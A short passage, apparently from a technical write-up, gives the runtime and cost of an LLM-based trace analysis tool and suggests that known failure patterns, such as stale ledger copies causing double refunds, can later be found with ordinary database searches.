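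An analysis takes 48 minutes and costs about $44 on average, though the cost rose to about $174 on a set of longer runs. An operator could use such a tool occasionally to discover patterns, then track the known ones more cheaply. For example, once the shop knows that old ledger copies lead to double refunds and stores the age of each belief's source on the payment span, an ordinary database search can find every later case without a language model.
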